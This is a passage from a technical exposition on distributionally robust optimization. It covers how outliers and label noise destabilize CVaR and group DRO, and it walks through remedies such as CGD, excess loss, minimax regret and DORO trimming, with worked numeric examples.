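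2. They trained a fresh network with ERM, deleted the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and repeated this on what was left. After five rounds they had deleted 1,000 examples and kept 4,049.
3. They ran all three methods again on the reduced training set. The two DRO methods now did well and were stable.
4. They flipped 20% of the labels in the reduced set at random and ran the methods once more. ERM got slightly worse, while both DRO methods lost much of their accuracy and became erratic again.

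The label flips are the stronger evidence. Zhai and colleagues added these outliers themselves, so they are certainly outliers, and the same flips that barely affected ERM ruined DRO. At 20% noise, the wrong labels could fill the whole CVaR tail for any α up to 0.2.

The recovery in the third stage is harder to interpret. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may leave some outliers in and remove some valid examples. It selects examples by their loss, which DRO also uses to assign weight, so deleting them will make DRO more stable whether or not they are outliers. In the 1,000-example dataset with ten wrong labels, deleting the 1% of examples with the highest loss removes exactly the outliers, but deleting the top 6% also removes the entire minority. Every remaining loss is then 0.1, so CVaR is stable, but the data no longer contain the minority it was meant to protect.

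That extreme case did not occur on COMPAS, where the groups are broad (White, Others, Male, Female) and worst-group accuracy improved. But there is another explanation that involves no bad data. Reoffending is hard to predict, and a person who reoffends unexpectedly is a valid example with a high loss. Suppose the best possible prediction is right for 70% of people and every record is correct. Deleting the 20% of examples with the highest losses then removes only people for whom the prediction was wrong, and the error rate falls from 30% to 12.5% (10 of the 80 people left out of every 100). The reduced dataset would be easier for DRO even though the original contained no outliers.

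The experiment shows that label noise is enough to break DRO, and that DRO's trouble on the original data comes from the high-loss examples. It doesn't show how many of those examples were errors. Checking the deleted records by hand would help, as would deleting only confirmed errors. In the doctoral thesis *Contextures*, Zhai (2025) concludes more broadly that heuristics such as reweighting examples usually don't work as expected when the data distribution shifts.

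### Why group labels are not a cure

With group labels, the adversary can't raise the weight of ten bad examples without raising the weight of their whole group. But when some groups are noisier than others, the valid examples in a group are not enough to limit the influence of the bad ones.

In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) tested group DRO on a simple dataset. Each example has two normally distributed features, and its class depends on whether their sum is positive. The dataset has two groups of 450 examples and a minority group of 100. They flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups and trained a linear classifier, which cannot memorize the flipped labels. Group DRO put all its weight on the noisy group, so it effectively trained on 450 examples, 90 of them mislabeled, and made no use of the 550 correctly labeled examples in the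 other two groups, including the minority group.

The reason is that the noisy group's loss has a floor. Even a model that knows the right answer for every example can do no better on labels with 20% random flips than to give the true class a probability of 0.8, for a loss of

$$-0.8\log0.8-0.2\log0.2\approx0.50.$$

The same model has a loss of $-\log0.8\approx0.22$ on the clean groups. More confidence would lower the loss on those groups but raise it on the noisy one. Group DRO minimizes only the highest group loss, so the model's confidence stays the same. The gap of 0.28 never closes, so the noisy group's weight keeps compounding.

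A small group can cause a similar problem even when every label is correct. In another of their simulations, the best decision boundary differs slightly between three groups, with 499, 499 and 2 examples. The middle group's boundary is the best compromise, but group DRO split its weight equally between the outer two groups, so half the weight went to two examples.

Piratla and colleagues propose to choose groups by how much training on them helps the others. At each step, the ideal choice is the group whose gradient step would most reduce the total loss over all groups. To a first approximation, this is the group $g$ with the largest sum of inner products $\sum_h \nabla\ell_g\cdot\nabla\ell_h$, where $\ell_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. Their algorithm, Common Gradient Descent (CGD), smooths the choice over time and uses the losses to set the scale of the gradients:

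$$q_g\ \leftarrow\ q_g\exp\Big(\eta_q\sum_h\sqrt{\ell_g\,\ell_h}\,\cos(\nabla\ell_g,\nabla\ell_h)\Big),$$

after which it rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the gradients of different groups are at right angles, only the term with $h=g$ survives. The exponent is then $\eta_q\ell_g$, and the update is the same as in group DRO.

The effect on a noisy group is easy to work out when the model can vary only its confidence. Just above a confidence of 0.8, a gradient step on the noisy group lowers confidence and a step on either clean group raises it, so the cosines are −1 between noisy and clean groups and +1 between the clean groups. The sum in the exponent is $0.50-2\sqrt{0.50\times0.22}\approx-0.16$ for the noisy group and about 0.11 for each clean one, so weight moves to the clean groups and confidence rises. At a confidence of about 0.88, the clean loss drops below a quarter of the noisy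 loss and the noisy group's sum turns positive. Weight then moves back to the noisy group, which keeps confidence from rising indefinitely, so CGD limits the influence of the noise here but does not remove it.

In the simulation, the worst-group test loss was 0.35 for group DRO and 0.25 for CGD. The variance of the learned parameters over six runs was 1.88 for group DRO and 0.32 for CGD. In a similar experiment with a deep network and images of handwritten digits, the worst-group accuracy was 85.9% for group DRO and 88.8% for CGD.

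Piratla and colleagues report the following worst-group accuracies on standard benchmarks. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other. FMoW consists of satellite images grouped by region.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | CGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 61.2% | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| CelebA | 45.2% | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| MultiNLI | 69.0% | 76.6% | 76.1% |
| CivilComments | 56.0% | 70.0% | 69.1% |
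| FMoW | 32.3% | 30.8% | 32.0% |

The clearest gains over group DRO are on Waterbirds and CelebA. On datasets from the WILDS collection, group DRO did worse than ERM in four out of five comparisons. This is consistent with differences in noise or difficulty between groups, but it's weak evidence for them. Most of the gaps were no larger than the variation between runs, and three of those four comparisons tested the models on domains absent from training, where group DRO has no guarantee.

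CGD also loses the worst-case guarantee. Its convergence theorem concerns the equally weighted average of the group losses, so a stationary point may still be bad for one group. In experiments, CGD still often does well on the worst group. On Waterbirds, fixed weights based on group size again come close, at 86.9%.

CGD needs group labels too, and errors in the class labels can corrupt them. In Waterbirds, a landbird on land that is mislabeled as a waterbird moves into the group of waterbirds on land. If 1% of the class labels were flipped at random, about 35 landbirds on land would join about 55 genuine waterbirds on land, so 39% of the smallest group would be mislabeled. Any method that gives this group extra weight also gives extra weight to the wrong labels, which may partly explain why group DRO did so badly on Waterbirds with 30% label noise.

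### Excess loss

Group DRO fails in the noisy-group example because it compares raw losses across groups with different floors, meaning the lowest loss any model could achieve on each group. An obvious fix is to subtract the floor. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.60 on a group with 20% random label flips and 0.45 on a clean minority. Group DRO focuses on the noisy group because its loss is higher. But if the floors are 0.50 for the noisy group and, say, 0.05 for the minority, the excess losses are 0.10 and 0.40, so training on excess loss would focus on the minority.

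This measures how much better the model could do on a group instead of how badly it does. Another model could learn to predict a neglected minority, but no model can remove the loss caused by random label noise.

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, used this idea on text. A language model assigns probabilities to sentences, and its standard measure is perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per word (lower is better). They found that a model trained only on Yelp restaurant reviews had a perplexity of 32 on such reviews. With a training set of 10% reviews and 90% news, this rose to 43. The natural remedy is to treat reviews as a minority and train with CVaR, but plain CVaR over sentences failed. Oren and colleagues made two changes:

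- The adversary reweights topics instead of sentences. An automatic clustering method sorts the training sentences into ten topics, which serve as pseudo-groups.
- The loss on each topic is relative to a baseline. For every topic, a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it estimates how unpredictable the text is, and the method subtracts this estimate from the loss.

Together, the changes lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training on the same mixture. Oren and colleagues also removed the changes one at a time. Without topics, perplexity exceeded 80 at α = 0.2, whatever the mixture, because the worst group could consist entirely of garbled sentences. Without the baseline, training concentrated almost completely on news, which is less predictable than reviews, and performance on reviews suffered. The baseline therefore corrected for differences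 in difficulty between topics, but it did not help against individual bad sentences, which the adversary could no longer single out once the data was grouped by topic.

### Minimax regret

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, turned excess loss into a general objective. The regret of a model on a distribution $Q$ is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any model in the same class can achieve on $Q$. Minimax regret optimization minimizes the worst regret instead of the worst loss:

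$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\Big[L(\theta,Q)-\inf_{\theta'}L(\theta',Q)\Big].$$

Their example of the difference uses two distributions and two candidate models. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to choose a single number close to both means, with squared error as the loss. The candidates are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Candidate | Loss on the constant | Loss on the coin | Worst loss | Worst regret |
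|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The true means are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is a sensible compromise. DRO gives 0.6. The coin's loss is always at least 0.25, so DRO accepts a much higher loss on the constant to reduce the coin's loss by 0.03. Minimax regret gives 0.3.

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example that favors DRO over minimax regret. Suppose three models have losses of 0, 0.5 and 0.51 on one distribution, and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on another. Their worst regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so minimax regret selects the second model, which has a loss of 0.9 on the second distribution. DRO selects the third, whose loss is never above 0.51. Most people would prefer DRO's choice. Regret on the first distribution is measured against a model that is useless on the second, so a model can have high regret and still perform reasonably well on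 both.

The objective also has a finite-data guarantee for bounded, well-behaved losses. If no distribution in the set gives any example more than $B$ times its original weight, the trained model's worst regret exceeds the best achievable by at most order $B/\sqrt n$. For groups of size α, $B$ is $1/\alpha$. The objective takes more computation than DRO because it requires the best model for every distribution in the set, and the computation for Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm grows in proportion to the number of distributions. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) gives methods for optimizing the same objective using random samples.

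Subtracting the floor only helps if the floor is high for bad data, and that depends on the ambiguity set. Suppose the adversary can choose any 1% of the examples and picks the ten mislabeled ones from the start of this section. A flexible model trained on those ten alone could fit them perfectly, so the floor is close to zero, the excess loss is still 5.0, and the outliers are as prominent as before. Regret reduces the effect of noise only when the noise is in a larger group with similar-looking correct examples, so that no model can fit both.

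Excess loss still fails when label errors are systematic. Waterbirds mislabels meadowlarks as waterbirds, and a reference model can learn this error and achieve a low loss on them. A model that correctly treats them as landbirds then has both a high loss and a high excess loss, so excess loss cannot distinguish the mislabelled species from a neglected minority group.

### What a poor reference model does

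In practice nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, so we have to use the loss of a trained reference model instead. The table compares three reference models on the same noisy group and clean minority, where the current model has losses of 0.60 and 0.45.

| Reference model | Its loss on the noisy group | Its loss on the minority | Excess, noisy group | Excess, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the best possible | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
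| Neglects the minority | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Memorized the training labels | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Only the reference close to the best possible puts the minority first. The middle row is the most worrying, because a reference trained with ERM on the same data is likely to rely on the same spurious correlation as the model it is meant to correct. Its high loss on the minority makes the group look inherently difficult, so the estimated room for improvement is small. The last row describes a large network that has fitted the flipped labels. Measuring the reference loss on held-out data avoids that problem, but the minority is still neglected.

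A weak reference can still be useful. Oren and colleagues point out that their baseline only has to be right up to a constant, since adding the same amount to every topic doesn't change which one is worst. So a model that looks at just one previous word could serve as the baseline for a much stronger one. In the two-group example, the true excess losses differ by 0.30, so the ranking stays correct as long as the reference overstates the minority's floor by no more than 0.30 relative to the noisy group's.

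*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) later used the same construction to choose how much text to take from each of the 22 domains in The Pile, a large public collection for training language models that includes Wikipedia, computer code and web pages. They trained a reference model with 280 million parameters normally, then trained a second model of the same size using group DRO on the excess loss over domains. They kept only the average domain weights from the second run and used them to train a model with 8 billion parameters. This model matched the accuracy of one trained on the default mixture in 2.6 times fewer steps, and its final accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher. Using only the second model's loss (which favours hard domains) or only the reference model's negative loss (which favours easy ones) did not give the same gains.

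*DoReMi* also shows that the method is sensitive to its details. When Xie and colleagues used 1-billion-parameter models for the two preliminary runs, the domain weights changed considerably. The largest increase was for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, whereas with smaller models it had been for a broader web crawl. The 1-billion-parameter model trained with group DRO was worse than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 domains, although the resulting domain weights still gave a better mixture than the default. Xie and colleagues suspect that the optimizer works less well for larger models.

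Their algorithm also sets negative excess losses to zero for each token (a word or piece of a word), because the group DRO update needs a loss that is never negative. This restores some of the effect of noise. If the excess loss on a domain's tokens is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average is 0 and the model has nothing to gain from the domain. Setting the negative values to zero raises the average to 0.5, which increases the domain's weight.

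## Why training becomes unstable

On COMPAS, the accuracy of both DRO methods jumped up and down during training, which Zhai and colleagues attributed to outliers. But worst-case training can also be unstable on clean data, because each step depends on only a few worst-case examples, and these change as the model learns.

### Six examples out of 128

Sagawa and colleagues trained their image classifiers on batches of 128. With α = 0.05, CVaR would use only the 5% of images with the highest loss. In a batch of that size this is 6.4 images, so six or seven images would determine the gradient.

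To see what this does to the noise, fix the threshold η and let $g$ be the gradient of one example's loss. An example above the threshold contributes $g/\alpha$ and any other contributes 0. A fraction α of examples lie above the threshold, so the expected contribution is $\bar g$, the mean gradient in the tail, and its expected squared size is $\alpha\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\text{tail}}\|g\|^2/\alpha^2$. Averaging over $n$ independent examples gives a variance of

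$$\frac1n\Big(\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{tail}}\|g\|^2}{\alpha}-\|\bar g\|^2\Big).$$

If the gradients in the tail stay about the same size, halving α at least doubles the variance. At α = 0.05, a batch needs 2,560 examples to have 128 in the tail. When no gradient is larger than $G$, the variance is at most $G^2/(\alpha n)$. Levy and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for the usual method, which selects the worst examples within each batch.

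They also show that chi-square DRO with a fixed radius has no such guarantee, because for any batch size there is a problem on which the variance is at least proportional to the radius. This could happen at α = 0.05, where the usual radius is 361, because putting all the weight on one example in a batch of 128 produces a divergence of only 127. The worst case for the batch is then its single highest loss, so one image determines the whole step.

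Small batches also bias the CVaR estimate downwards. In the clean dataset of 1,000 examples, the 50 minority examples have a loss of 2.0 and the rest have a loss of 0.1, so CVaR at α = 0.05 is 2.0. A random batch of 128 has 6.4 minority examples on average. If it has only four, majority examples fill the rest of the tail and the batch's CVaR drops to 1.29. If it has nine, the CVaR is still 2.0, so batches with extra minority examples don't offset batches with too few. The average CVaR is about 1.71 across batches of 128 and 1.32 across batches of 20. ERM doesn't have this bias because the expected average loss of a random batch equals the average loss over the whole dataset.

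In general, the average CVaR over batches is at most the CVaR of the full dataset. This is because a batch's CVaR is the minimum of its dual objective over η, so it can't be higher than that objective's value at the η that is optimal for the full dataset. The average of that value over batches is exactly the full CVaR.

Bias alone makes training minimize a slightly different objective, with a softer boundary between the tail and the rest of the data, but it doesn't make training erratic. Levy and colleagues nevertheless designed a remedy based on multilevel Monte Carlo. It computes the gradient on a small batch and adds a correction, the difference between the gradient on a larger batch and the average of the gradients on that batch's two halves. The method draws the size of the larger batch at random, rarely choosing big ones, and divides the correction by the probability of drawing that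 size. On average this reproduces the gradient of a very large batch, with computation that grows only with the logarithm of that batch's size.

In their experiments, which trained linear classifiers on ImageNet and on 60,000 handwritten digits mixed with 600 typed ones, the multilevel method did worse than ordinary batches. The bias it was meant to correct was small in nearly every case once batches had more than ten examples, and its occasional large corrections added so much variance that it never came within 2% of the best objective value in the timing comparison. Ordinary batches of 50 to 5,000 examples reached that mark with 9 to 36 times less computation than training on the full dataset at every step. So, at least for convex problems, ordinary batches that aren't tiny are the practical choice.

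*Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019) aims to reduce the variance by changing which examples enter the batch. Its algorithm, Ada-CVaR, keeps a sampling weight for every training example and raises it when the example has a high loss. The weights are capped so that no example is more than 1/α times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling. Every example in the batch then contributes a gradient of normal size, instead of a few contributing gradients 20 times larger.

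With deep image classifiers, Ada-CVaR reached 85% training accuracy in 7 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 9 for ERM. Standard CVaR training through the dual never got above 70%. It usually produced numerical overflows at the learning rates that suited the other methods, so Curi and colleagues had to use much smaller ones. It also tended to give every class a similar probability, which keeps the worst losses low but makes the classifier poor. Ada-CVaR doesn't help with outliers, though, because its sampler learns to draw a mislabelled image more often if the image's loss stays high.

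### A worst case that keeps moving

Even without sampling noise, a model can oscillate because each update changes which examples are worst. The earlier service has two equal groups of users, who want the values −1 and 1, so CVaR at α = 0.5 uses only the group with the higher loss. If the loss is squared distance and training starts at θ = 0.05 with a step size of 0.1, the first step moves θ to −0.16 because the group that wants −1 is slightly worse off. The other group is then worse off, and the next step moves θ to 0.07. Eventually θ alternates indefinitely between about −0.11 and 0.11, while ERM would approach 0 smoothly from the same start. With a step size of 0.01, the range shrinks to between about −0.01 and 0.01.

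Group DRO makes the switching less abrupt by adjusting its weights gradually. Sagawa and colleagues considered this important for stability because training was unstable in some of their settings with an earlier algorithm from Oren and colleagues, which picked the worst group at every step. Group DRO also avoids the bias of batch CVaR. For fixed weights, its objective is a weighted sum of group averages, and *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) proves that several ways of drawing groups and examples give unbiased gradients.

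The group losses are still noisy, especially for small groups. A random batch of 128 Waterbirds images contains on average 1.5 waterbirds on land, so one strange image can dominate that group's loss.

Suppose a minority group and a majority group each have a true average loss of 0.5 and start with equal weight. The majority's loss is 0.5 in each of three batches. The minority's loss is 2.5 in the first batch because of an unusual image, 0.5 in the second, and 0.1 in the third by chance. The update multiplies each weight by $\exp(\eta_q\times\text{loss})$, where $\eta_q$ is the step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. With $\eta_q=1$, the first batch multiplies the minority's weight by $e^{2.5}\approx12.2$ and the majority's by $e^{0.5}\approx1.6$, so the minority's share becomes $12.2/(12.2+1.6)\approx0.88$. The table gives the minority's weight after each batch for three step sizes,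 ignoring any effect of the model's own learning.

| Step size $\eta_q$ | Start | After batch 1 | After batch 2 | After batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.504 |

The second batch is typical and does not undo the first batch's effect on the weights. The logarithm of the ratio of the two weights is $\eta_q$ times the running total of the loss differences, so noise accumulates like a random walk. If the difference has a standard deviation of 1 per step, then after 10,000 steps the log ratio has a standard deviation of 1 with $\eta_q=0.01$ and 10 with $\eta_q=0.1$. In real training, a group with extra weight usually improves, which counteracts this drift. A smaller step size reduces the noise but slows the response to a group that really is doing badly. With $\eta_q=0.01$ and a persistent loss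 gap of 1, the weight ratio takes about 70 updates to double.

Several recent algorithms change how group weights are updated. In *CTC-DRO* (2025), a paper on multilingual speech recognition, a group's weight grows more slowly the more weight it already has. At equilibrium, a group's weight plus a smoothing constant is proportional to its loss. This prevents the collapse that Piratla and colleagues produced with one noisy group and two clean ones. I calculate that the noisy group settles at about 65% of the weight instead of 100%, assuming the model can vary only its confidence and the smoothing constant is close to zero. *STaR-DRO* (2026) divides each group's loss by the average loss in the batch, so doubling every loss in a batch doesn't change the update. It also smooths the weights over time and never gives a group less than its normal emphasis.

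The target also moves when the groups change during training. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) train language models on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, and group the problems by how often the model has recently solved them within eight attempts. As the model improves, problems move to easier groups. A problem changes group only when its success rate crosses the boundary by some margin, so chance results don't move it back and forth.

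The algorithm bases the weights on a moving average of each group's loss, with a limit on extreme values, and mixes in a little uniform weight. Old losses gradually lose their influence on a moving average, unlike on the running total in ordinary group DRO. If each new batch counts for 10% of the average, the unusual image in the example above raises the minority's weight to 0.55 instead of 0.88 at $\eta_q=1$, and the effect then fades by about 10% per step. In a small test on MATH, a set of competition problems, worst-group accuracy was 33.9% with standard training, 37.7% with a class-based version of group DRO and 39.6% with the smoothed version. The class-based version concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while the smoothed version spread it over about 24. These results fit the theory, though a gap of 1.9 points on one benchmark is modest evidence.

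Bad data probably does less damage there than in image classification, where a mislabelled photograph still affects the gradient. The underlying training method reinforces answers that score above the average for the same problem. If a problem's answer key is wrong and no attempt matches it, every attempt scores zero and none is above average, so the problem contributes no reward gradient however much weight it has.

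*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) bounds the average gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss under the current weights, assuming no sampling noise. One term of the bound is proportional to the model's step size, so smaller steps give the weights more time to adjust as the model changes.

### Outliers in a small tail

Outliers make the sampling noise much worse because they are few and nearly always land in the tail. At a contamination rate of 1%, a batch of 128 has 1.28 outliers on average. About 28% of batches have none, and about 14% have three or more. If all the outliers in one of those 14% land in the tail, they carry at least 47% of the CVaR weight at α = 0.05.

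These outliers also pull in the opposite direction from the valid examples. Return to the model that can't tell its inputs apart and can only choose a probability $p$ for the correct class. When outliers have a share $s$ of the weight, the push on the model's logit is

$$(1-s)(1-p)-s\,p=1-p-s.$$

At the CVaR solution, $p=0.8$, this is $0.2-s$. A batch without outliers pushes confidence up by 0.2, and a batch with three pushes it down by 0.27. Under ERM, at its solution of $p=0.99$, the same batches push confidence up by 0.010 and down by 0.013. CVaR therefore makes these swings $1/\alpha = 20$ times larger, but it increases the standard deviation of ordinary sampling noise only by a factor of about $\sqrt{1/\alpha} \approx 4.5$.

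Large batches also smooth this out, because the outliers' share stays close to its average of 20%. But the model still settles at a confidence of 0.8 instead of 0.99, so outliers can have far too much influence even when training is stable.

### Smooth losses and jumping accuracy

Zhai and colleagues found that on the original COMPAS data, the DRO losses fell steadily on both the training and test sets while the accuracies fluctuated. They concluded that outliers, rather than an optimization issue, caused the instability.

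A steadily falling loss rules out divergence and means the optimizer was making progress on its objective. It doesn't rule out noisy gradients or a moving tail as the cause of the jumps in accuracy, because accuracy can change a lot while the loss barely moves. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 for many people, and a small update lowers it to 0.49. The loss on each person rises only from 0.67 to 0.71, but each prediction goes from right to wrong. Reoffending is hard to predict, and CVaR tends to push probabilities towards ½, so many predictions may have been close to ½.

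Predictions on an example can also change from one epoch to the next without affecting the CVaR objective, as long as the example's loss stays below CVaR's threshold. This could happen even in a dataset with no outliers.

The evidence that outliers cause the instability comes from the label flips, which made DRO erratic again on the reduced dataset. Repeating the runs with much larger batches and smaller steps would help separate the causes. If the jumps disappeared on the original data, then sampling noise or the moving tail of high-loss examples was at least part of the cause, perhaps amplified by outliers.

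### Networks that fit every example

This explanation assumes that some losses stay high. In a network large enough to fit every training example, even the mislabelled ones, all the group losses approach zero. The group weights then stop changing, and the gradients they multiply are also close to zero.

Sagawa and colleagues prevented a perfect fit in one of two ways. The first was to raise the penalty on the squared size of the parameters from the default of 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The second was to stop training early, after one epoch instead of 300 for Waterbirds, one instead of 50 for CelebA, and three instead of 20 for MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with ERM first and group DRO second in each cell.

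| Dataset | Near-perfect fit | Strong penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% / 76.9% | 21.3% / 84.6% | 6.7% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% / 41.1% | 37.8% / 86.7% | 25.0% / 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% / 66.4% | – | 66.0% / 77.7% |

Regularization lowers ERM's worst-group accuracy on the two image datasets. When the penalty keeps the model from fitting all the training data, ERM loses accuracy on the small groups. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy on the *training* set was only 35.7%, against 97.5% for group DRO. The penalty also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO's high worst-group accuracy carries over to new images. Penalties didn't help on MultiNLI, which is why that cell is empty.

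Small groups still generalize less well than large ones. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tunable constant. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. The adjustment gives small groups more weight even when their training loss is low, so it would also increase the influence of wrong labels in those groups.

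*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains the first column of the table more generally. It covers any method that trains on a weighted sum of the example losses, whether the weights are fixed or change at every step. These methods include CVaR, chi-square DRO and group DRO.

The core of the argument is that when a linear model has more parameters than examples and is trained with squared loss until it fits them exactly, weighting the examples differently does not change the final parameters. The gradient on example $i$ is a multiple of its input vector $x_i$, so every update adds some combination of the input vectors to the parameters, however the examples are weighted. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one set of parameters reachable in this way fits all the data. Take two examples, $x_1=(1,1,0)$ with target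 1 and $x_2=(0,1,1)$ with target −1, and start from zero. The only combination that fits both is $x_1-x_2=(1,0,-1)$. Giving the second example 100 times the weight changes the path and speed of training, but the model still ends at $(1,0,-1)$.

The other results extend this in several directions, each with conditions:

- For very wide fully connected networks with squared loss, which behave almost like linear models during training, the predictions end up close to those of ERM. The example weights must settle at positive values, the learning rate must be small and training must continue for long enough.
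- For linear classifiers with logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction approaches the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. The weights again make no difference, as long as they settle at positive values.
- A penalty on the parameters changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to keep the training loss well above zero. With squared loss, a final training loss below $\epsilon$ keeps the predictions of a wide network within about $\sqrt\epsilon$ of those of unpenalized ERM.

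The classification result doesn't strictly cover CVaR, which gives most examples a weight of exactly zero at each step, or practical networks, which aren't infinitely wide. On Waterbirds, group DRO beat ERM by 17 points even though both fitted the training set perfectly, so in that case the path training took probably did affect the final model. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can help on easy tasks, but they point to earlier comparisons in which reweighting rarely beat ERM on realistic tasks. They suggest better pretraining, losses that demand wider margins for small groups, or losses whose tails shrink slowly enough for the weights to keep having an effect.

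If the network fits every example in a dataset with outliers, the wrong labels stop causing instability, but the network has memorized them and the worst-case objective no longer protects any group. Stopping early or adding a strong penalty restores the objective's influence by keeping some losses high, but the mislabelled examples are likely to have some of the highest losses.

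## Trimming the highest losses

If outliers have the highest losses, a simple fix is to discard the examples with the highest losses and then take the worst case over the rest. Zhai and colleagues developed this idea into DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization) to answer the question that Hashimoto and colleagues had left open. DORO relies on outliers having higher losses than valid examples, including those from groups on which the model performs poorly.

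### The risk and the algorithm

For a given model, DORO considers every way of splitting the training distribution into a part to keep and a fraction ε to discard. Its risk is the smallest DRO risk that any such split can achieve:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{DORO}}(\theta)=\inf_{P'}\Big\{\mathcal{R}_{\text{DRO}}(\theta;P')\ :\ P_{\text{train}}=(1-\varepsilon)P'+\varepsilon\tilde P'\ \text{for some}\ \tilde P'\Big\}.$$

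This combines the optimism of robust statistics with the pessimism of DRO, because $P'$ is chosen to favour the model and the adversary then picks the worst reweighting of $P'$. CVaR and the chi-square risk never fall when a loss rises, so discarding the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses always gives the lowest risk. CVaR-DORO therefore discards that fraction and averages the losses over the next-highest fraction, α(1 − ε).

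Nobody knows the true contamination rate, so the user must choose ε. Zhai and colleagues point out that ε only has to be at least as large as the true rate. The clean distribution is then one of the candidates for $P'$, so the DORO risk never exceeds the DRO risk on clean data.

Each training step works on a batch of $n$ examples:

1. Compute the losses and sort them.
2. Drop the $\lfloor\varepsilon n\rfloor$ highest, where the brackets mean rounding down.
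3. Find the threshold η that minimizes the dual formula for CVaR or chi-square DRO on the remaining examples.
4. Hold η fixed and take one gradient step on the model.

DORO never deletes data permanently, because an example dropped from one batch can return in a later one. This distinguishes it from the cleaning procedure that Zhai and colleagues used on COMPAS, and also lets it handle streaming data. In *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) also filter out poorly fitting observations during training, within a Bayesian form of DRO.

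The rounding in the second step matters when ε is small. At ε = 0.005, DORO drops no examples from a batch of fewer than 200, so it is identical to DRO. The published experiments avoid this. The CelebA experiments used batches of 400, so ε = 0.005 drops two images. The COMPAS and CivilComments experiments used batches of 128, so ε = 0.2 drops 25 examples for COMPAS and ε = 0.01 drops one for CivilComments.

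Dropping a fixed number of examples is still imprecise because the number of outliers varies between batches. If 1% of the data are outliers and the algorithm drops one example from each batch of 128, batches without an outlier lose a valid example. About 37% of batches contain at least two outliers, so at least one remains after trimming.

### When the highest losses are the wrong ones

The dataset of 1,000 examples shows how much the central assumption matters. It has 50 minority examples with a loss of 2.0, ten mislabelled majority examples, and 940 correctly labelled majority examples with a loss of 0.1. The table shows the results of CVaR-DORO at α = 0.05, first when the mislabelled examples have a loss of 5.0 and then when they have a loss of 1.5.

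| Loss on the outliers | ε | Dropped | CVaR of the rest | Minority's weight | Outliers' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0 | nothing | 2.6 | 80% | 20% |
| 5.0 | 0.01 | 10 outliers | 2.0 | 100% | 0% |
| 5.0 | 0.06 | 10 outliers, 50 minority | 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0 | nothing | 2.0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 10 minority | 1.9 | 81% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 50 minority | 0.4 | 0% | 21% |

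When the outliers have a loss of 5.0 and ε is set correctly, trimming removes all ten of them, and the objective is again the minority's own loss. If their loss is 1.5 instead, trimming does harm. Plain CVaR already gave the outliers no weight because the minority had higher losses, but DORO drops ten minority examples and moves nearly all of their weight to the outliers.

The third row shows the danger in the advice that ε only has to be large enough. Overestimating ε by five percentage points removes the whole minority, even though every outlier has a higher loss than every valid example. The theory accounts for this only through error bounds that get worse as ε grows.

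A loss of 1.5 means the model gives the recorded label a probability of 22%, which is quite possible for a wrong label early in training. Trimming becomes more accurate as the model learns the minority, but it may also slow that learning. A dropped example contributes no gradient, so its loss will probably stay high and the algorithm will probably drop it again. Random batches reduce this effect, because the algorithm keeps a minority example whenever enough others in its batch have higher losses.

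### What the theorems guarantee

Zhai and colleagues prove three results about the DORO risk. They assume that the loss is non-negative and that one of its moments on clean data is finite. Write $\sigma_{2k}$ for the size of that moment, so that $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell^{2k}]=\sigma_{2k}^{2k}$. Larger values of $k$ rule out heavier tails. If $\hat\theta$ minimizes the CVaR-DORO risk on contaminated data, then on clean data

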